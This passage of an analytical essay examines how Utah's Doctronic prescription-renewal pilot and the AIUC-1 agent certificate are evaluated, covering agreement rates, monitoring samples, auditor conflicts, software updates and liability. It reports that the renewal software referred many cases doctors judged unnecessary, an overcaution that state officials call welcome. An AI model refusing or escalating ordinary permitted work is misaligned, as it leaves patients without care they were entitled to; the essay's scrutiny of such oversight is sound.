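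Legion's first gate requires more than 98% agreement, so neither 91% nor 97% would pass. Doctors agreed with 69% of the software's referrals and called the other 31% overly cautious, which puts agreement across all decisions at about 85% (0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69), also too low to pass. It isn't clear exactly how Legion has to count agreement, and an unnecessary referral is much less serious than a bad renewal. Still, Doctronic could fail the state's rules for Legion while meeting its own, which set no numerical threshold.

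The latest figures cover January to September 2026. Doctronic gave the data to the state, the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained it, and the public radio station KUER published it on 22 October. According to the summary in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), patients made 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600. Thirteen renewals raised safety concerns, and both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI on each of them.

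Fewer than 600 out of 2,317 is coverage of about 26% at most, which is hard to reconcile with a 72% approval rate. Presumably many requests dropped out before the software made a recommendation, because the patient's identity check failed, the drug wasn't on the list or the patient gave up. The state should publish the number lost at each step, because an agent that finishes only a quarter of its cases may be finishing the easy ones.

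The rate is more than 2% if all 13 flagged renewals were among those the AI completed, and lower if they came from a larger group of reviewed cases. A flag also doesn't mean that a patient was injured. In the first phase, a doctor could stop a bad renewal before it reached the pharmacy. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's early status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, rated the reported disagreements between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk", based on analyses that Doctronic supplied.

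The company also reports no adverse events, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. As long as doctors approve every renewal, a clean record reflects their judgment as well as the software's performance, and the plan is to remove their prior approval. Doctronic also has to report only harm it knows about, and a patient hospitalized two months after a renewal may never connect the two.

Monitoring in the third phase would cover few cases at this volume. Six hundred renewals in nine months is about 67 a month, so a 5–10% sample would be three to seven cases a month. If 2% of renewals raised a safety concern, the sample would include one about every 15 months at the 5% rate, or every seven or eight months at the 10% rate.

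### What neither the software nor the reviewers could see

The doctors judged each renewal mostly on the information the AI had gathered. If that information left out a patient's failing kidneys, the doctor reading the AI's summary probably didn't know about them and would agree with the AI.

*When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription*, an article by four researchers published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2026, makes a related criticism. As quoted by Nonalgorithmic, it notes that public documents don't show whether the system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes, and that "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Patients taking levothyroxine, a thyroid drug on the list, need periodic blood tests. The software asks them whether they have had the right tests, but they can easily misremember.

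But ordinary renewals have the same weakness, which critics of the pilot tend not to mention. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) points out that emergency doctors often prescribe without a full history, and that in primary care a covering clinician may work through a queue of refill requests with little review of recent tests. It also acknowledges research linking reliance on incomplete histories to prescription errors, particularly for patients who take many drugs. The state has since tightened its health record requirements and removed one drug from the list.

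The fair comparison is therefore with the refill a patient would otherwise get. Nobody has made that comparison, though it wouldn't be hard. Reviewers could take 600 of Doctronic's renewals and 600 from ordinary clinics, hide which was which, and check them all against the full medical record. At 20 minutes a case, this would take 400 hours. They could then track the patients' outcomes over the next 90 days. This would measure outcomes instead of agreement, and show whether the software does better or worse than ordinary clinics.

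### The medical board objects

In a letter of 20 April, eleven members of the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension. Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on the wrong treatment for years. The board also complained that it learned of the agreement only after the system went live.

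The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was already operating safely, because several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and a doctor was still approving every renewal. They also said they could cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

That is quite a good answer to the demand for an immediate halt, but not to the worry about later phases, when a doctor approves the prescription after it has gone out or not at all. And "if safety benchmarks are not met" means little when the agreement lists things to measure, such as the rate of agreement with doctors, but never states what result would be too low.

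The board isn't neutral, since doctors earn money from the visits that a $4 renewal replaces. But its request that doctors examine such proposals beforehand was reasonable. When Perrone reported on the pilot in July, the five people overseeing it were AI specialists and none was a doctor. The state has since set up a working group with the board.

### Who checks, and what happens after an update

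The doctors who reviewed the first five months of renewals worked for Doctronic. Gujarat's auditors, whom the factories chose and paid, had a similar conflict of interest and reported far too many passes. Doctronic's doctors reported disagreeing with the software in 9% of cases, so they evidently weren't approving everything, but the company has a lot to gain from a higher rate of agreement.

The state initially planned no independent check, according to *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, which summarises a critique by the health-law scholar Michelle Mello. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing Doctronic's figures. On 5 October the state announced outside evaluators and new pilots for acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, according to Stevens (2026), *Utah launches health care AI push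 with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on, according to Bruce (2026), *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*.

This is an improvement, but its value depends on what the evaluators can see. If Doctronic picks the cases or provides only its own summaries, the evaluators can check little more than its arithmetic. They need a random sample of cases that includes approved renewals, along with the patients' records.

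The biggest gap is in how the scheme handles software updates. In its proposal, Doctronic promises "continuous system optimization", including feeding clinical outcomes back into the AI's training, but the agreement doesn't require the count of reviewed patients to restart when the software changes. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system", which was found to be too cautious, to approve more medications.

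If it did this perfectly and kept every case that doctors had called an unnecessary referral, the software would approve about 81% of cases instead of 72%. The old version had referred those extra nine points of cases as doubtful, so its record on the easier 72% wouldn't predict how the software would handle them. Any such change should wait for a fresh set of reviewed cases. State officials seem in no hurry to make one, since they wrote in the data sheet that overcaution is "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

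Mello shares this worry and warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes after approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

Patients may also find it hard to get compensation. The agreement preserves their right to sue, and Doctronic carries malpractice insurance. But the *JAMA Internal Medicine* critics found that Doctronic's terms of service capped damages and required individual arbitration. The agreement also excuses the company from the usual duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. A patient would need that record to prove what went wrong. The state's slides list changes to the terms to clarify liability.

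### AIUC-1, a certificate for agents in general

AIUC-1 comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also arranges insurance for AI agents. No law requires the certificate. A vendor gets one mainly to reassure business customers, so unlike Doctronic, it will want to advertise its certification.

In late 2025, the standard's requirements fell into six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Some requirements call for tests in which outside specialists try to trick the agent, provoke harmful answers, make it invent facts and get it to misuse its tools. Others call for documents, such as a policy on customer data, a plan for responding to failures and a record of who is responsible for what. An independent audit firm checks both kinds of evidence.

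The certificate lasts a year, and outside testers must retest the agent at least every three months. This retesting rule is stronger than any in Doctronic's agreement, but a vendor that updates its agent weekly could still release about 13 versions between tests.

AIUC-1's main weakness as a predictor of safe performance is its broad scope. The same standard covers a voice agent that books appointments and a support agent that pays refunds, so it can't specify the correct actions for either job. An agent might resist every attack and keep customers' data private while misreading the shop's refund policy in 5% of cases. The tests could therefore be a poor guide to whether an agent does its ordinary work correctly, even if they are a good guide to whether strangers can hijack it.

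The record of hospital accreditation suggests that the documents deserve less weight than the tests, so a buyer should ask for the test report as well as the certificate. "Passed adversarial testing" could mean that 3,000 varied attacks all failed, or only that 30 did. The buyer should also ask which version the testers attacked and which tools were switched on.

The link to insurance is the most interesting part of the design because the insurer has to pay for the damage a bad agent causes. Claims also provide a measure of outcomes that the insurer has a financial reason to record carefully.

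A company that both writes the standard and earns money from insurance has a reason to want many certified customers, and in a young market it makes sales before claims come in. Claims are also rare. Suppose 100 uncertified agents would produce four claims a year, and 100 certified ones produce two. If certification made no difference, there would still be a 24% chance of seeing two claims or fewer, so it would take several years, or many more agents, to tell whether certification had reduced the risk. Claims also omit any harm that the victim never notices or that the policy excludes.

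### What a user can reasonably believe

A patient using Doctronic can trust that the state has barred the software from prescribing controlled drugs or starting new treatments and, during the first phase, that a doctor has approved the renewal. The results so far don't justify believing that the software is safe without that doctor, especially for drugs that need blood tests or that few other patients have requested. Patients taking such drugs should use the option to ask for a human.

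If Legion's software passes both gates, Legion's agreement would support a stronger belief, that doctors looking at the same information would rarely disagree with the software about a fairly uniform group of drugs. Doctors' agreement with the software can't establish whether the patients do well.

A business buying an agent with an AIUC-1 certificate can believe that outsiders attacked some version of it in the past few months and that an auditor found the required policies in place. That is a decent reason to shortlist the agent. Before letting it pay refunds, the business should still run it on a few hundred of its own past requests, while an employee makes the actual decisions.
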